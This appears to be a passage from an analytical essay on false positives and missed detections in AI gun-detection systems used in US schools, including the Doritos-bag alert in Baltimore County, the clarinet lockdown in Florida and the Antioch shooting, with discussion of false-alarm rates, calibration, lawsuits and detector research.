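The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, rather than to the bag itself. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the grip, the lighting and the bag's colouring. He told the *Banner* that the image still looked like a gun to most people, but Allen said it looked like a bag of chips when police showed it to him.

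The district's officials may have had an easier task than Omnilert's monitors, because the company sent them a short video along with the image. If the video settled the question, giving video to the monitors or the classifier could help more than further training on still images.

### Are 99% of the alerts false?

According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the students' lawsuit cites the inspector general as finding that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. In the *Banner*'s slightly different account of the report, the software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required staff to alert the police. An alert about a toy gun in a school play doesn't require police either, but it isn't the same kind of error as an alert about a snack. The district has to decide whether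 a toy gun is a target or a look-alike before it can count false positives.

Even if all the alerts were false, the classifier's false-positive rate could be tiny. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*). The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If the software examined only one image per camera per minute for ten hours a day, it would process 5.7 million images daily, and 12 false alarms would be about two per million images.

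At that pace, the county would have about 4,400 false alarms a year. If one in 1,000 got past the people who should stop it, armed police would respond to about four a year. Reducing either the number of false alarms or the share that gets past them tenfold would lower this to about 0.4, and the second doesn't require a new classifier. WMAR-2 News reported in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* that police went to Parkville High School after an Omnilert alert a few weeks after the Kenwood incident and found no weapon.

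The Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to the complaint as IBTimes UK described it in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four Black Students*. A calibrated program would be wrong about one in ten alerts with that rating, so this case alone is little evidence of miscalibration. But if most alerts are rated near 90% and fewer than 1% involve a real threat, a principal who reads the rating as the probability of a real threat will greatly overestimate the danger. The district could check this by grouping its past alerts by rating and counting how many in each group showed a gun.

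The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race. Allen is Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is weak evidence because a program that receives no information about race can still raise more false alarms for one group, for instance if dark objects are harder to see against darker skin in poor light. A test for this would compare false-positive rates across groups of students filmed with the same objects under the same lighting.

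### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. CBS News reported in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* that they accuse the defendants of unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence, among other things. They want damages and a ban on Omnilert in the county's schools until the district improves its training and protocols. The suit is therefore as much about the handling of the alert as about the software. No court has ruled on whether the principal overrode the cancellation, as the students allege, or didn't know about it, as school officials have said.

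In 2025, Omnilert and the district both said the system worked as intended. After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised and told WMAR-2 News that its software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It added that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district declined to discuss the lawsuit with the station, but told TMZ that it uses Omnilert in all its schools as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

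Omnilert's argument is sound for the first decision, whether to show an image to a reviewer, because checking a harmless image takes little effort. It doesn't justify the approval by the company's own monitors, whose job is to reject harmless images. A low threshold is safe only if a cancelled alert can't reach the police by another route.

### A clarinet held like a rifle

In the Florida case, the human review itself failed. On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, and the school went into lockdown. According to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025), the student was dressed in camouflage and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

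ZeroEyes has analysts check each detection before it alerts a school. In a news report on the AI Incident Database, co-founder Sam Alaimo defended the alert by saying that the image strongly resembled a shooter. But according to Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, dispatchers told an officer after police had arrived that, on closer review, the object might be a band instrument. The image apparently had enough detail to raise that doubt, so a slower look, or a second analyst who didn't know the first one's answer, might have prevented the lockdown. Either check would have delayed the alert, which would have been harmful if the rifle had been real.

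Clothing and pose probably misled the program and the people. An opposite-label pair would show the same student in the same camouflage and stance, once with a clarinet and once with a replica rifle. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun* that ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. That variety should help the software miss fewer guns, but it doesn't teach it what a clarinet looks like. The company has published little about its false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it also trains on look-alikes.

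### Detectors trained on things people hold

*Object Detection Binary Classifiers Methodology Based on Deep Learning to Identify Small Objects Handled Similarly* (Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues, 2020) describes weapon detectors trained on images of pistols, knives and hand-held look-alikes, namely smartphones, banknotes, purses and cards. One network finds the regions of a frame that may contain such an object. In one version of the method, a separate classifier for each pair of classes then decides between the two, such as pistol or smartphone. The six classes make 15 pairs, and the program combines the 15 answers.

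This method gave fewer false positives than a single detector for all the classes. The comparison supports using specialised classifiers for objects that are easily confused. Measuring how much the look-alike images contributed would require another detector, trained on the same weapons without the phones and purses. The collection also contains no clarinets or crisp packets, and the earlier results on text give little reason to assume that training on phones would help a detector tell those objects from weapons.

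Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues later gave a network both the hand region and the outline of the person's pose, in *Handgun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2021). It detected handguns better than earlier methods. Pose helps when the gun is barely visible. But the clarinet was also held like a rifle, so a detector that uses pose needs harmless examples in shooting poses even more than one that looks only at the object.

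Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*).

### When the gun is out of view

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed one student in the cafeteria, wounded another and killed himself. Omnilert's gun detection system was running at the school and raised no alarm. The company told CBS News that the gun "was not visible to the camera" and that no vision-based system could have detected it (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*).

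Omnilert later made a narrower claim to Undark, that the attacker had not brandished the gun in view of the cameras running gun detection. This does not settle whether a camera without the software could have seen the gun. The company now recommends turning detection on for every eligible camera where feasible. A survivor of the shooting has since sued the company, as Landymore reported in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

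The classifier at Antioch never received an image of the gun, so neither more look-alikes in training nor a lower threshold would have helped. Even an alarm at the moment the attacker drew the gun could have prevented little, because he fired 10 shots within 17 seconds. The *C*_FN in the threshold formula should include only the harm that an alarm would have prevented.

A school therefore needs to know how often the software would fail to warn of an attack before the first shot, which a developer can't measure on test images. Suppose the software detects 99% of the guns that appear on camera, but only 40% of guns appear before the first shot. It would then give warning of about 40% of attacks. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% would add less than half a percentage point, while cameras that showed 60% of guns before the first shot would raise the share of attacks with a warning to about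 59%.
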